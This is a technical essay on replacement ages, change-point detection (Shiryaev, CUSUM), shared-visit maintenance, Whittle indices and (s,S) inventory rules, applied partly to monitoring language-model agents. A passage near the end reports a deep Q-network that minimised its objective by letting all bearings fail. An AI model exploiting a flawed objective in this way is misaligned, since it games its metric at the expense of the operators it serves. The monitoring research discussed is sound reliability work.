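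With $R(t) = e^{-t^2}$, $c_p = 1$ and $c_f = 10$, the hazard is $2t$, the mean lifetime is 0.886 and the right side is 1/9. The solution is $T^* \approx 0.34$. Replacing at that age costs 6.1 per unit of time, compared with $10/0.886 \approx 11.3$ for running every unit until it fails. About 11% of units still fail before their planned replacement. The exact age matters little, since replacing at 0.5 costs only 7% more than replacing at 0.34.

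If the hazard is constant, so that $R(t) = e^{-\lambda t}$, the left side is zero for every $T$. Early replacement then never lowers the average cost, because a unit that has survived so far is as good as a new one. With the same replacement costs and mean lifetime as before, replacing at 0.34 would cost 13.7 per unit of time, compared with 11.3 for waiting until failure. If the hazard falls with age, the left side is negative and early replacement is even less worthwhile.

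So the owner can tolerate some error in the best age, but needs to be right about whether the hazard rises. The best age can also depend heavily on the assumed model. *Unified Modelling of Infrastructure Asset Performance Deterioration* (2025) compares two models of infrastructure deterioration and finds best replacement ages of 45 and 59 years.

Until a new unit fails, the owner learns only that it still works, so any deterministic policy amounts to choosing a replacement age in advance, and no theorem is needed to show that the policy is a threshold. The theorem is less trivial when the owner has more options. *Optimal Minimal-Repair and Replacement Problem Under Average Cost Criterion* (Ohnishi, 1997) adds a minimal repair, which gets a failed unit running again without making it any younger. If the hazard rises without bound, a policy with two age limits is optimal. The owner repairs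 the unit if it fails before the first limit, replaces it if it fails after that, and replaces a working unit when it reaches the second limit. The second limit satisfies the same equation as before, with the new average cost on the right-hand side.

Restarting long sessions on a schedule lowers an agent's risk per step only if its hazard, the chance of a serious mistake at the next step, rises as a session goes on. Logs can show whether it does, but pooling logs from easy and hard tasks is misleading. Suppose half of all sessions fail with probability 1% per step and the other half, on harder tasks, with probability 10%. The pooled hazard starts at 5.5% and drops to 1.1% after fifty steps because almost all the hard sessions have failed by then, even though the hazard within each session is constant. Pooling can also hide a hazard that rises within every session, so the agent should estimate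 the hazard separately for tasks of similar difficulty.

### Watching for a hidden change

Suppose an agent writes records through a connector that may silently start corrupting them. Corruption begins with probability 1% at each step and never stops on its own. The agent checks one record per step. The check fails 10% of the time before corruption begins and 50% of the time afterward. Pausing the job needlessly counts as a loss of 100, and each further step of corrupted writing counts as a loss of 1.

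Shiryaev posed the general version in the early 1960s. A change happens at an unknown time $\theta$, with probability $q$ at each step if it hasn't happened yet. Readings follow the distribution $f_0$ before the change and $f_1$ from then on. The agent picks an alarm time $\tau$ to minimise

$$a\,P(\tau < \theta) + d\,E[(\tau-\theta)^+]$$

where $a$ is the cost of a false alarm, $d$ is the cost of each step of delay, and $(\tau-\theta)^+$ is the delay, or zero if the alarm came early.

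The agent's belief $\pi$ is the probability that the change has already happened, given the readings so far. It updates $\pi$ in two stages. First it allows for a change during the latest step, which gives $\tilde\pi = \pi + (1-\pi)q$. Then it applies Bayes' rule to the new reading $x$:

$$\pi' = \frac{\tilde\pi f_1(x)}{\tilde\pi f_1(x) + (1-\tilde\pi) f_0(x)}$$

If the connector starts out healthy and the first five checks all fail, the belief goes to 5%, 23%, 61%, 89% and 98%. The belief summarises everything in the past readings that helps predict the future, so it can serve as the state of a Markov decision process:

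$$V(\pi) = \min\{\, a(1-\pi),\ d\pi + E[V(\pi')] \,\}$$

The best policy is to raise the alarm once $\pi$ reaches some limit $\pi^*$. The proof relies on the cost of continuing being concave in $\pi$, meaning that its graph never lies below the straight line between two of its points. A plan specifies what to do after every possible sequence of readings. Each plan has one expected cost if the change has already happened and another if it hasn't, so its cost at belief $\pi$ is a weighted average of the two, which is a straight line in $\pi$. The cost of continuing is the lowest of these lines at each belief, over all plans that start by continuing, and the minimum of a set of straight lines is concave.

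The cost of an immediate alarm, $a(1-\pi)$, is also a straight line. The cost of continuing minus the cost of raising the alarm is therefore concave, and the points where a concave function is zero or positive form a single interval. This interval includes $\pi = 1$, where the alarm costs nothing and continuing costs at least $d$. The agent should therefore raise the alarm whenever $\pi$ is at or above some threshold. The argument holds for any $f_0$ and $f_1$.

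Comparing an alarm now with an alarm one step later gives a limit of $aq/(aq+d)$, which is 50% for the connector. That is far too low, because a passed check can bring the belief back down. (The disk whose rounds could corrupt old results had the same problem.) A better plan at 50% is to take one more reading, raise the alarm if the check fails, and otherwise wait for two failures in a row. Its expected loss is 4.0 if corruption has begun and 54.2 if it hasn't, against 0 and 100 for an immediate alarm. The plan's overall expected loss is lower at any belief below 92%, so the true limit is at least that high. The Bellman equation shows that an alarm is best at 98%. The agent should therefore keep going after four straight failures and pause the job after the fifth.

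### The CUSUM rule

Shiryaev's rule requires the change probability $q$ and both costs. An agent often knows none of these, especially for a fault that has never occurred. The CUSUM rule (short for cumulative sum), which Page introduced in 1954, needs only the two distributions. It keeps a running score and raises the alarm when the score reaches $h$:

$$S_t = \max\Big(0,\ S_{t-1} + \log\frac{f_1(x_t)}{f_0(x_t)}\Big)$$

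For the connector, a failed check adds 1.61 and a passed check subtracts 0.59, but the score never goes below zero. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses CUSUM to stop a model's reasoning once its answer has settled. It explains that setting the alarm limit to $h = \log\gamma$ guarantees an average of at least $\gamma$ readings before a false alarm. With $\gamma = 100$, the limit is 4.61, so three failures in a row are enough to trigger the alarm.

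Shiryaev's rule and CUSUM both multiply the accumulated evidence by the same likelihood ratio at every step. Under Shiryaev's update, the odds $O = \pi/(1-\pi)$ become $\frac{O+q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}$. The rule adds $q$ each time because the change may only just have happened. CUSUM instead discards accumulated evidence against a change by resetting its sum to zero whenever it turns negative.

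They are optimal in different senses. Lorden's criterion, from 1971, takes the expected delay for the worst possible time of change and the worst possible readings before it. Lorden proved that, among all rules that average at least $\gamma$ readings before a false alarm, CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay in the limit of large $\gamma$. Moustakides proved in 1986 that this holds exactly, not only in the limit. When false alarms are rare, the smallest achievable delay is roughly

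$$\frac{\log \gamma}{D}, \qquad D = E_1\Big[\log\frac{f_1(x)}{f_0(x)}\Big]$$

where $E_1$ averages over readings after the change, so $D$ is the average evidence per reading. For the connector $D$ is 0.51, which gives about nine checks.

These results assume that the agent knows $f_0$ and $f_1$ and that readings are independent within each regime. A language model's successive outputs depend on one another, so *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests looking for a change in the distribution of each interaction given the earlier ones.

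Even a perfectly specified CUSUM will raise a false alarm if the agent runs long enough, which matters if the response to an alarm is hard to undo. *ToolChain-CRC* (2026) instead limits the probability of *ever* raising a false alarm to $\delta$. Its score starts at 1, doesn't grow on average while the agent's risk stays acceptable, and triggers the alarm at $1/\delta$. Such a score can fall during a long safe period, and new evidence then has to offset the drop before the alarm sounds. CUSUM avoids this delay by resetting.

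### Where a single limit fails

With more than two hidden states, a single probability no longer describes the agent's belief. Suppose the connector can develop a mild fault that causes a loss of 1 per step or a severe one that causes a loss of 20. A 60% chance of the mild fault gives an expected loss of 0.6 per step, while a 10% chance of the severe one gives 2. A threshold on the total probability of a fault would be reached in the first case before the second, even though the second has the higher expected loss. The agent needs a boundary in the space of beliefs, which is a triangle for three states.

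Lovejoy (1987) gives conditions under which the cost of a hidden-state problem rises as the belief gets worse. The states must have a known order from best to worst, and each action must cost at least as much in a worse state. As the state gets worse, a worse reading must never become less likely relative to a better one, and neither must a worse next state. This condition on transitions is stricter than the increasing failure rate of the previous section, because the order of beliefs must be preserved when they are updated by Bayes' rule. If stopping costs the same in every state, or if the modeller can subtract its cost without violating these conditions, the best policy has a single boundary between continuing and stopping.

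With three or more hidden states, a threshold on the belief isn't a single number, because some beliefs can't be ranked. For example, an even split between the best and worst of three states is neither better nor worse than certainty about the middle one. Flory and colleagues model a wind turbine with an observed wear level and a hidden environment. They prove that a belief threshold is optimal at each wear level, but their proof covers only two environment states.

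Modelling a fault that is either present or absent can also take more than two states. If the chance of a change depends on how long the system has been running, the modeller can represent this with several hidden "before" states that all produce the same readings. According to *Quickest Detection with Social Learning* (Krishnamurthy, 2010), the required ordering of costs holds automatically when the chance of change is constant. With several "before" states, the designer may have to choose false-alarm penalties that make it hold.

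Paid inspections can make a single limit suboptimal even with two hidden states. Suppose the agent can continue, replace, or pay a fee for a perfect inspection. The costs of inspecting and replacing are linear in the probability of a fault, while the cost of continuing is concave. By the same argument as before, inspecting and replacing are each best on at most one interval, and the replacement interval extends to certainty of a fault. Continuing is best everywhere else, which can be two separate intervals. As the probability of a fault rises, the best action can therefore go from continue to inspect, back to continue, and then to replace. Ross described this four-part pattern in a 1971 paper on quality control. The agent may continue just below the replacement limit because the chance of finding a healthy machine is too small to justify the fee, while running for one more period is still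 slightly cheaper than replacing.

Failures can also occur when the monitor sees other agents' decisions instead of their readings. In Krishnamurthy's model, agents act in turn. Each sees the earlier decisions and one private reading, then chooses the action that is best for itself. Once the shared belief is strong enough, an agent makes the same choice whatever its own reading shows. Its decision then gives no information about that reading, so every later agent is in the same position. *Dynamics of Social Networks* (2022) separates this herding region from a learning region, where decisions still reveal the readings and the belief updates as usual.

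In one of Krishnamurthy's examples, readings are 85% accurate, a false alarm costs 2, each step of delay costs 1.8, and the discount factor is 0.8. If the chance of a new change is small enough to ignore, solving the Bellman equation with these numbers gives the following policy:

| Probability that the change has happened | Do decisions still reveal readings? | Best action |
|---|---|---|
| below 18% | no | wait |
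| 18% to 31% | no | raise the alarm |
| 31% to 38% | yes | wait |
| above 38% | yes, up to 94% | raise the alarm |

If the probability of a change is 25% and the monitor will get no more readings, the expected loss is 1.5 for raising an alarm and 2.25 for waiting forever, so the monitor should raise the alarm. If the probability is 35% but the monitor will get another reading at the next decision, the expected loss is 1.16 for waiting for that reading and 1.30 for raising an alarm immediately. The monitor should therefore wait, even though a change is more likely than in the first case.

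A program that monitors a chain of AI reviewers could face this problem if each reviewer reads the earlier verdicts before giving its own. Krishnamurthy proves that detection from decisions never performs better than detection from the underlying readings. The obvious remedy is to have reviewers pass on their evidence or judge independently. If neither is possible, a single limit can still be optimal under the ordering conditions and one more, which ensures that once the belief enters the region where stopping looks best one step ahead, no later decision can move it out.

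### Alarms on language-model agents

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) applies a belief threshold to a small model that can hand its task to a stronger one partway through an answer. The hidden state is whether the small model will succeed, and signals such as its uncertainty about each token update the belief. The expected loss from handing over is the same at every belief, while the expected loss from continuing falls as success becomes more likely. The best policy is therefore to hand over when the believed probability of success is at or below a threshold, which depends on how many steps remain.

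In a simulation with 40 steps per answer, the small model succeeded 60% of the time and the strong one 90%. The best limit stayed between 2% and 8% for almost the whole answer, because another step added little cost and brought new evidence, then jumped to 75% at the last step. This policy got 96.0% of answers right at a cost of 0.111 per query. A rule that ignored the value of future evidence started with a limit of 83% and handed over most queries at the first step. It got 93.4% right at a cost of 0.129.

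The warning signals mattered more than the exact limit. When Shaikh made 30% of the simulated failures look exactly like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the small model handed over less often. In a first test with real coding models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, handing over partway through an answer did better than deciding after a complete answer at the same cost, but that test used a constant limit instead of the optimal schedule.

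Detection can be much slower in practice than the theoretical limit. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, treats the first invented token in a model's output as the change. With one false alarm allowed per hundred sound tokens, the theoretical minimum delay is about 1.3 tokens. On 2,700 test outputs, the best CUSUM detector took 11.5 tokens and caught only 24% of onsets. A CUSUM that modeled $f_0$ and $f_1$ as simple bell curves took about 41. The best detector's learned score captured less than a quarter of the information that Itkin estimated was in the signals, and neither recalibrating it nor adding another source of evidence helped. A run of invented text lasts 11 tokens on average, so even a successful alarm often arrives as the run is ending.

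A limit tuned for one agent may be useless for another. Dubey (2026), in *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, collected 2,823 runs of tool-using agents, mostly on small models, and fed prediction errors from healthy behaviour into a CUSUM. When a monitor calibrated on one model was moved to another on the same task, it separated failed from healthy runs no better than chance and raised alarms on 75% of the healthy ones. After recalibration on the new model, it ranked a failed run above a healthy one 88.5% of the time.

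An agent's speed can affect whether a warning score reaches its limit. Modgil (2026), in *Bistable by Construction*, replayed 20 debugging runs through a monitor whose score rises with signs of trouble and halves every 150 seconds. With actions one second apart, the score crossed its limit in every run and stayed above it. With actions 150 seconds apart, it never reached the limit. A CUSUM that counts actions instead of seconds raised the same alarms at every speed. Its behaviour was therefore predictable but not necessarily useful, since none of the triggers matched the moments when human annotators would have stepped in.

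Where an agent can check the outcome directly, a simple rule can outperform subtler ones. In *Blind to What They Can Fix* (Cao, Deng and Kersting, 2026), AI agents wrote programs that ran without them, along with checks intended to detect when the programs' assumptions broke. The researchers then changed the environment, and in four of five settings the checks missed at least half of the resulting failures. In the three of those four settings where the program had access to its own results, a one-line rule that raised an alarm when successes fell below half their usual number missed only 7% to 9% of failures.

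The missed alarms led to avoidable losses, because the agents could usually repair the program once they were called back. Cao and colleagues replayed ten-day deployments of failing programs in two settings. The deployments kept 46% and 56% of their normal value with the programs' own checks, and 82% in both settings with an alarm that went off when a day's successes halved. In the fourth setting, a program that compiled reports had no way to check whether a report was correct. When the researchers told one of the models, Codex, that only its checks would call it back, it wrote checks that compared answers from independent requests, and the share of failures missed fell from 95% to zero. Three open models given the same instruction still missed 84% or more.

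Dubey found a similar advantage for exact checks. Recomputing an agent's stated total from the tool results it had received caught 60% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 healthy runs. The statistical monitor caught 54% and raised false alarms on 17% of healthy runs. Adding a check that the agent had made every required tool call raised the share of failures caught to 96%. Rolling each flagged run back to its last fact-gathering step and rerunning it from there raised overall success from 52% to 73%.

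That repair works only if the agent can still undo what it did after the failure began. In both Shiryaev's problem and CUSUM, the penalty for delay grows step by step, which doesn't fit a single deletion or payment. In an outside collection of agent runs that Dubey tested, 61% of failed runs ended within three steps of the first error, which left the monitor almost no time to gather evidence. If one of those steps can be irreversible, the agent has to check the action before taking it.

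## Maintaining several machines that share a repair visit

The rules so far apply to one machine at a time. For an owner with several machines, giving each its own limit is optimal as long as decisions about one machine don't affect the cost of decisions about another, but they do when the machines share a repair visit.

Suppose a visit costs 10, regardless of how many machines the repairer works on, and each part replaced costs another 3. Replacing one worn part now would save 7 in later breakdowns. If the repairer comes out for this part alone, the owner would pay 13 to save 7, so the part should stay. If another machine has already brought the repairer out, the owner would pay only 3 to save 7, so the part should be replaced. The part is equally worn in both cases, so no fixed limit on its wear gives the right decision in both.

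### A limit that depends on the other machines

Let $b_i$ be the amount that replacing part $i$ now would save. Once the repairer is there, every part with $b_i > 3$ is worth replacing, and each contributes $b_i - 3$ toward the cost of the visit. The visit therefore pays if these contributions add up to more than 10. Two parts worth 7 contribute 8, which is too little. Three contribute 12, which is enough, although none of them would justify a visit alone. If the other machines contribute $S_i$ in total, the owner should replace part $i$ when

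$$b_i > \max(3,\ 13 - S_i)$$

so the limit for one part falls from 13 to 3 as the others wear out.

This calculation takes the savings as given. Over time, the saving from replacing a part now also depends on when the next visit would happen anyway. Let $w$ list the wear levels of all machines, let $Z$ be the set that the owner replaces (which must include any failed ones), and let $A(w_i)$ be the cost of running machine $i$ for a period. The Bellman equation is then

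$$V(w) = \min_Z \Big\{ 10\cdot \mathbf{1}[Z \neq \emptyset] + 3|Z| + \sum_{i \notin Z} A(w_i) + \gamma\, E[V(w') \mid w, Z] \Big\}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[Z \neq \emptyset]$ is 1 if the owner replaces anything and 0 otherwise. If visits were free and the machines wore independently, every term would belong to a single machine. The sum of the single-machine value functions would solve the equation, and the control-limit theorem would apply to each machine separately. The visit cost belongs to no machine in particular, so the equation no longer splits up.

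Solving the joint problem directly soon becomes impractical as machines are added. Ten copies of the earlier four-level machine have about a million joint states, and each machine's limit is a table with 262,144 entries, one for each combination of the other nine machines' levels. *Managing engineering systems with large state and action spaces* (Andriotis and Papakonstantinou, 2018) gives the example of 20 components with five states each, which have nearly $10^{14}$ joint states.

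### When an older neighbor is a reason to wait

Özekici (1988) worked out the structure of the best joint policy in *Optimal Periodic Replacement of Multicomponent Reliability Systems*. For any fixed age of one part, the best rule for the other is still a control limit. If the best action is to replace both parts, it remains so when either is older. But the best policy can replace part 2 when part 1 is young and replace nothing when part 1 is older and part 2's age is unchanged.

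For example, suppose machine A needs an overhaul every ten weeks, which costs 40 plus 10 for the visit. Machine B has a worn part that wastes 2 per week, and a new one costs 3. If A's overhaul is eight weeks away, replacing B's part now costs 13, while waiting costs 16 in waste plus 3 for the part, so the owner should call the repairer now. If the overhaul is three weeks away, waiting costs only 9, so the owner should wait. Overhauling A early doesn't help, because each week lost between overhauls costs about 5 and saves only 2 in waste on B. As A ages, the best action for B's part therefore changes from replacing it to leaving it, then back to replacing it once the overhaul is due.

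Hidden wear complicates the policy. *Maintenance optimization of a two-component system with mixed observability* (2026) analyzes two parts that share a setup cost, where the owner can see one part's wear but must infer the other's. Replacing both parts beats replacing neither once the evidence of hidden wear passes a threshold, and that threshold falls as the visible part wears. There is no such threshold between replacing nothing and replacing only the visible part.

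An owner may not need the exact policy, though. An $(n,N)$ rule replaces a part when it fails or reaches age $N$, and replaces the other part at the same time if its age is at least $n$. In *Analysis and computation of (n,N) strategies for maintenance of a two-component system*, Van der Duyn Schouten and Vanneste (1989) compared the best such rule with the optimal policy for two identical parts, using five lifetime distributions and nine sets of costs. The two policies had the same cost, to the precision reported, in 30 of the 45 cases, and the simple rule cost 0.51% more in the worst case. The irregularities that Özekici described did appear in their optimal policies, but removing them added almost nothing to the cost.

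### Scoring machines when repair slots are scarce

If the repairer comes every day anyway, the visit cost no longer affects the choice, but the repairer may only have time for $m$ of the $N$ machines each day. Choosing which machines to repair is then a restless bandit problem, "restless" because machines keep changing while they wait. *Markovian restless bandits and index policies* (Niño-Mora, 2023) reviews the theory. Finding the exact optimum is PSPACE-hard in general, which is stronger evidence of intractability than NP-hardness.

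Peter Whittle proposed a compromise in the 1980s. His method considers each machine alone and charges a price $\lambda$ each time it gets attention. The Whittle index of a state is the price at which attending to the machine and leaving it are equally good. Each day the repairer attends to the $m$ machines with the highest indices.

The index exists if the set of states in which leaving the machine alone is best never shrinks as the price rises, and eventually includes every state. For a replacement problem, this means the control limit never falls as the price rises. According to Niño-Mora, most proofs first show that a threshold rule is optimal at every price, then check that the threshold moves in one direction as the price rises. The single-machine theorem therefore supplies the first step.

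The original four-level machine makes this concrete. Suppose a separate emergency crew handles failures, so the price applies only to planned replacements, and the aim is the lowest long-run average cost. Replacing at level 1 costs $(3+\lambda)/6$ per period. Replacing at level 2 costs $(5.33 + 0.67\lambda)/9.33$, because a third of the machines fail first. The two are equal at $\lambda = 0.75$, which is the index of level 1. The same calculation gives the other entries, including those for a machine whose failure costs 30 instead of 10:

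| Wear level | Index if failure costs 10 | Index if failure costs 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −3 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 8.25 |
| 2 | 4.73 | 20.18 |

A repairer with one free slot should therefore choose the expensive machine at level 1 over the cheap one at level 2, even though the expensive machine is less worn. The owner needs only one short table for each type of machine, however large the fleet. *Conditions for indexability of restless bandits* (2020) gives an algorithm that computes the index whenever it exists. The number of steps grows with the cube of the number of states.

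The index rule is optimal for a relaxed problem in which the repairer attends to $m$ machines on average instead of exactly $m$ each day. Whittle conjectured that it would also be nearly optimal for the real problem in large fleets, meaning that the loss per machine goes to zero as $N$ grows with $m/N$ fixed. Weber and Weiss showed that this can fail even when the index exists, but proved the conjecture under the extra condition that the equation describing a very large fleet under the index rule settles to the same equilibrium from any starting point. Three-state machines always meet this condition, but that guarantee doesn't cover the four-level machine. *Near-optimality for infinite-horizon restless bandits with many arms* (2022) notes that most work using the index never proves that it is near-optimal for the problem being studied.

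Newer policies do not need the extra condition. The policy in *Restless Bandits with Average Reward* (Hong, Xie and colleagues, 2023) simulates the best single-machine policy for each machine and steers the real fleet toward the simulated one. Its gap to the optimum shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{N}$.

None of these limits guarantees good performance for a small fleet. *Approximation Algorithms for Restless Bandit Problems* (2007) constructs a case with two machines and one repairer who can't interrupt a job. While the valuable machine works, its index is negative, so the repairer starts on the other one. The valuable machine then breaks and has to wait, and it ends up broken almost all the time. The index rule can therefore do arbitrarily badly compared with ignoring the other machine.

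### Learned policies against threshold rules

Deep reinforcement learning trains a neural network by trial and error, usually in a simulator, and doesn't need a table of joint states. Its reported advantage over threshold rules depends heavily on how well the researchers tuned the thresholds.

Andriotis and Papakonstantinou tested learned policies on systems where losses multiply if several components are damaged at once. With five components, they could calculate the exact optimum, and the learned policy came within 5% of it. With ten components and perfect inspections, the best of four optimised threshold rules cost 13.7% more than the best learned policy. The gap grew to 26% when inspections were only 90% accurate, but the thresholds were still those optimised for perfect inspections and used only the latest reading, while the network received a belief. On a bridge with 25 components,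 they tuned the thresholds for noisy inspections and applied them to beliefs. The gap was 5.8%, even though all components had to share the same thresholds.

A later benchmark, *IMP-MARL* (Leroy, Morato and colleagues, 2023), includes the shared visit explicitly. It simulates systems with up to 100 components, each with its own learning agent. In one version, any inspection or repair triggers a "campaign cost" for the whole system. The researchers tuned the baseline by searching over how often to inspect and how many components to inspect at a time, but they fixed its repair rule in advance. With a campaign cost and fewer than 50 components, the learned policies had only a limited advantage, because the baseline grouped its inspections automatically while the agents had to learn to coordinate. Above 50 components the advantage was substantial. In systems that large, some component needed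 work at almost every step, so grouping the work could save little of the campaign cost. The baseline's rigid inspection schedule may have been the bigger handicap there.

More recent work doesn't always use a strong baseline. *Graph-Based Inference and Topology-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Railway Network Management* (2026) trains agents on a network of 52 track sections. The only fixed rule it compares them with is to tamp the track at every step, which the paper calls naive and uses as a lower bound. Beating that rule is little evidence that the agents would beat a tuned threshold.

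Koutas and Straub (2026), in *Branching out*, compared their method with two threshold rules whose thresholds they had optimised. One rule gave each part its own limit on the probability of failure, and the other set a limit on the reliability of the whole system. Their method looks one step ahead and compares every combination of parts to replace, rather than using a learned network. With two components, it cost up to 35% less than the best threshold rule, and with five, up to 65% less. When the shared cost was small, all the policies performed about equally well. Neither threshold rule had the separate, lower limit that an $(n,N)$ rule applies to parts that can share a visit, so adding one might close some of the gap.

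The largest reported difference between a planner and a threshold rule probably has little to do with thresholds. *Planning or Learning* (Lee, Venkatraman and Farahat, 2026) simulated six bearings that share one repair crew for 8,000 steps. A planner that searched 20 steps ahead and ruled out failures had a total cost of 49,176. An untuned rule that services a bearing when less than a quarter of its life remains had a total cost of 231,336. Under the paper's cost formula, six bearings cost 48,000 to run and each service adds a net 24, so the rule must have carried out 7,639 services, compared with the planner's 49. A rule that actually waited until a quarter of each bearing's life remained would perform about 65 services and cost about 49,600, less than 1% more than the planner.

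One of the two learned policies in the same study, a deep Q-network, almost entirely stopped maintaining the bearings. When a failure cost 5,000, it let all six fail, for a total cost of only 37,534. Lee and colleagues suggest that discounting made distant failures look unimportant. A simpler explanation is that a failed bearing incurs its penalty once and then adds no further cost, while a working one costs 1 per step. At this penalty, keeping a bearing alive throughout costs at least 8,000, while letting even the longest-lived one fail costs 7,803. Letting the bearings fail therefore minimized the objective, which penalized permanent failure too lightly. Keeping them alive had the lower cost only at a penalty of 10,000. At that penalty, the Q-network's cost was 36% higher than the planner's. The other learned policy's cost was 11% higher than the planner's, and it still lost 1.2 bearings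 per run.

### Scheduling restarts across linked services

An agent that maintains many services may have to warn users, take a backup and get an engineer on call before a risky restart, and most of that work is the same for one restart as for five. Under an $(n,N)$ rule, the agent would open a maintenance window when any service's leaked memory reaches $N$, and would also restart every other service whose leaked memory is above $n$. With 20 memory levels there are only 210 possible pairs, so the agent can try them all in a simulation built from its logs. It should also account for windows that are already scheduled. If one is due on Thursday, a mildly leaking service can often wait until then, even if the agent would otherwise have restarted it today.

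If the windows are already scheduled but the engineer can supervise only three restarts in each, the agent can rank the services by their Whittle indices. That ranking assumes each service changes state independently of the others. Linked services often don't, because a crash in one can send its traffic to another and overload the second.

Grouping restarts also assumes that doing two together never costs more than doing them separately, as van der Duyn Schouten and Vanneste require. Two replicas that back each other up violate this assumption. Restarting one may go unnoticed, but restarting both at once takes the service down, so the agent should restart them in separate windows. Faulty updates create the same problem on a larger scale. If an update converts stored data to a format that the old version can't read, installing it everywhere in one window saves a few setup costs but risks damaging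 all the data before anyone notices the fault. The agent should then update one service first and the rest in a second window, despite the extra setup cost.

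## Reordering stock before it runs out

A supplier may charge the same delivery fee for 5 units or 500, and an agent that tops up a prepaid account may need the same human approval for any amount. Frequent small orders repeat these fees and approvals, while rare large ones leave stock idle. For a broad class of these problems, the best policy is an (s,S) rule, under which the agent orders enough to bring stock up to $S$ when it falls below $s$, and otherwise orders nothing.

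### The problem with and without a fixed cost

At the start of each period the agent has stock $x$ and decides how much to order. An order costs $K$ plus $c$ per unit and arrives immediately. Customers then demand a random number of units $D$. The agent knows the distribution of $D$, which is the same every period and doesn't depend on past demand. If demand exceeds the stock, customers wait for the next order and $x$ becomes negative, so $x=-3$ means the agent owes three units. At the end of the period the agent pays $h$ for each unit left over and $b$ for each unit owed.

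Let $y$ be the stock just after ordering and $L(y)$ the expected cost of leftovers and shortages. With $n$ periods to go, the lowest expected cost satisfies

$$V_n(x) = \min_{y \ge x}\big\{K\cdot\mathbf{1}[y>x] + G_n(y)\big\} - cx, \qquad G_n(y) = cy + L(y) + \gamma E[V_{n-1}(y-D)]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[y>x]$ is 1 if the agent orders and 0 otherwise. An order can only add stock, so it pays exactly when $G_n$ is lower by more than $K$ somewhere to the right of $x$.

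Without a fixed cost ($K=0$), the best policy is a base-stock rule, which orders up to a target $S$ whenever stock is below it. *Stochastic Inventory Control*, a chapter of course notes, proves this by induction on convexity. If $V_{n-1}$ is convex, then so is $G_n$, because $L$ is convex and averaging over demand preserves convexity. $G_n$ therefore has a minimum at some $S$ and never decreases above it, so the agent should order up to $S$ when stock is below $S$ and order nothing otherwise. Apart from the term $-cx$, the new value function is flat up to $S$ and follows $G_n$ above it, so it is also convex, which completes the induction step.

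A fixed cost breaks this argument after one step. Suppose only one period remains, $G(y) = (y-10)^2$ and $K=9$. The best level to order up to is $S=10$, where $G$ is zero, so ordering costs 9 from any lower level. With 6 units in stock, ordering nothing costs 16, so the agent should order. With 8 units, ordering nothing costs 4, so it should wait. The two choices cost the same at 7 units, so the reorder point is $s=7$.

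The lowest achievable cost is therefore 9 at every stock level up to 7. It then falls to 0 at 10 and rises again. This function isn't convex, because its values at 4 and 10 average 4.5 but its value at 7, halfway between them, is 9. With another period to go, the agent has to add this function to the next $L$, and the old proof doesn't rule out several local minima in the sum. The best policy could then be to order at low stock, wait at a higher level, and order again at a still higher one.

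### K-convexity

According to Gallego and Sethi (2004), in *K-Convexity in ℜn*, the idea of delaying orders until stock was low appealed to researchers in the 1950s, but they couldn't prove that it was optimal because the value function was neither convex nor concave. Scarf solved the problem in 1960 with a weaker property. A function $f$ is $K$-convex if, for all $x \le y$ and all $\theta$ between 0 and 1,

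$$f(\theta x + (1-\theta)y) \ \le\ \theta f(x) + (1-\theta)\,\big(f(y)+K\big)$$

Geometrically, $f$ is $K$-convex if, between any two points on its graph, the graph never rises above the straight line from the left point to the point $K$ above the right one. Gallego and Sethi describe this as visibility, meaning that an observer standing $K$ above the right point can see the left point without the graph blocking the view. The right point is the one raised because the agent pays $K$ to move right and can't move left.

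In the example, the points at 4 and 10 have heights 9 and 0. Lifting the second by 9 makes the line between them flat at height 9, and the graph just touches it at 7. A $K$-convex function can have several local minima and can jump downwards by at most $K$, but not upwards.

### From K-convexity to one reorder point

The first step of the proof is to show that $G_n$ is $K$-convex whenever $V_{n-1}$ is. Shifting a $K$-convex function by a random demand and averaging over that demand keeps it $K$-convex. Multiplying the result by $\gamma$ makes it $\gamma K$-convex, which implies $K$-convexity when $\gamma \le 1$. Adding the convex functions $cy$ and $L(y)$ keeps it $K$-convex.

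The step with $\gamma$ relies on the fee staying the same. Suppose the fee is 1 today and 9 tomorrow, and tomorrow's costs are those of the one-period example. There is no demand today and no discounting, and each unit held overnight costs 1. With no stock, the agent should wait and pay 9 tomorrow, because ordering today costs at least 11. With 5 units, it should order today, because ordering costs 11 and waiting costs 14. The agent therefore orders when it has more stock but not when it has less. For this reason, the theorem allows the fee to change over time only if today's fee is at least $\gamma$ times tomorrow's.

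Now let $S$ be the level at which $G_n$ is lowest, and let $s$ be the lowest level at which $G_n(s) = K + G_n(S)$. The lines from the definition settle what to do at each stock level $x$:

- **Below $s$, order up to $S$.** Join the point at $x$ to the lifted point at $S$, which has the same height as the point at $s$. If $G_n(x)$ were lower than that height, the line would pass below the graph at $s$, which $K$-convexity forbids. Ordering therefore costs no more than waiting.
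- **Between $s$ and $S$, wait.** The line from $s$ to the lifted point at $S$ is flat, and the graph stays below it. So $G_n(x) \le K + G_n(S)$, and even the best possible order doesn't pay for its fee.
- **Above $S$, wait.** Take any higher level $y$. The line from $S$ to the lifted point at $y$ never rises above $K + G_n(y)$, because $S$ is the lowest point of the graph. So $G_n(x) \le K + G_n(y)$, and moving to $y$ doesn't pay.

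To continue the induction, we must show that $V_n$ is $K$-convex. Apart from the term $-cx$, which doesn't affect $K$-convexity, $V_n$ is flat at height $K+G_n(S)$ up to $s$ and equals $G_n$ afterwards. Two points on the same side of $s$ satisfy the condition. If the points are on opposite sides, the right-hand point, once raised by $K$, is at least as high as the flat part, so the line joining it to the left-hand point never falls below the flat part. Between $s$ and the right-hand point, the graph lies below the line from $s$ to the raised point. That line lies below the line from the left-hand point, which starts at the same height but further left.

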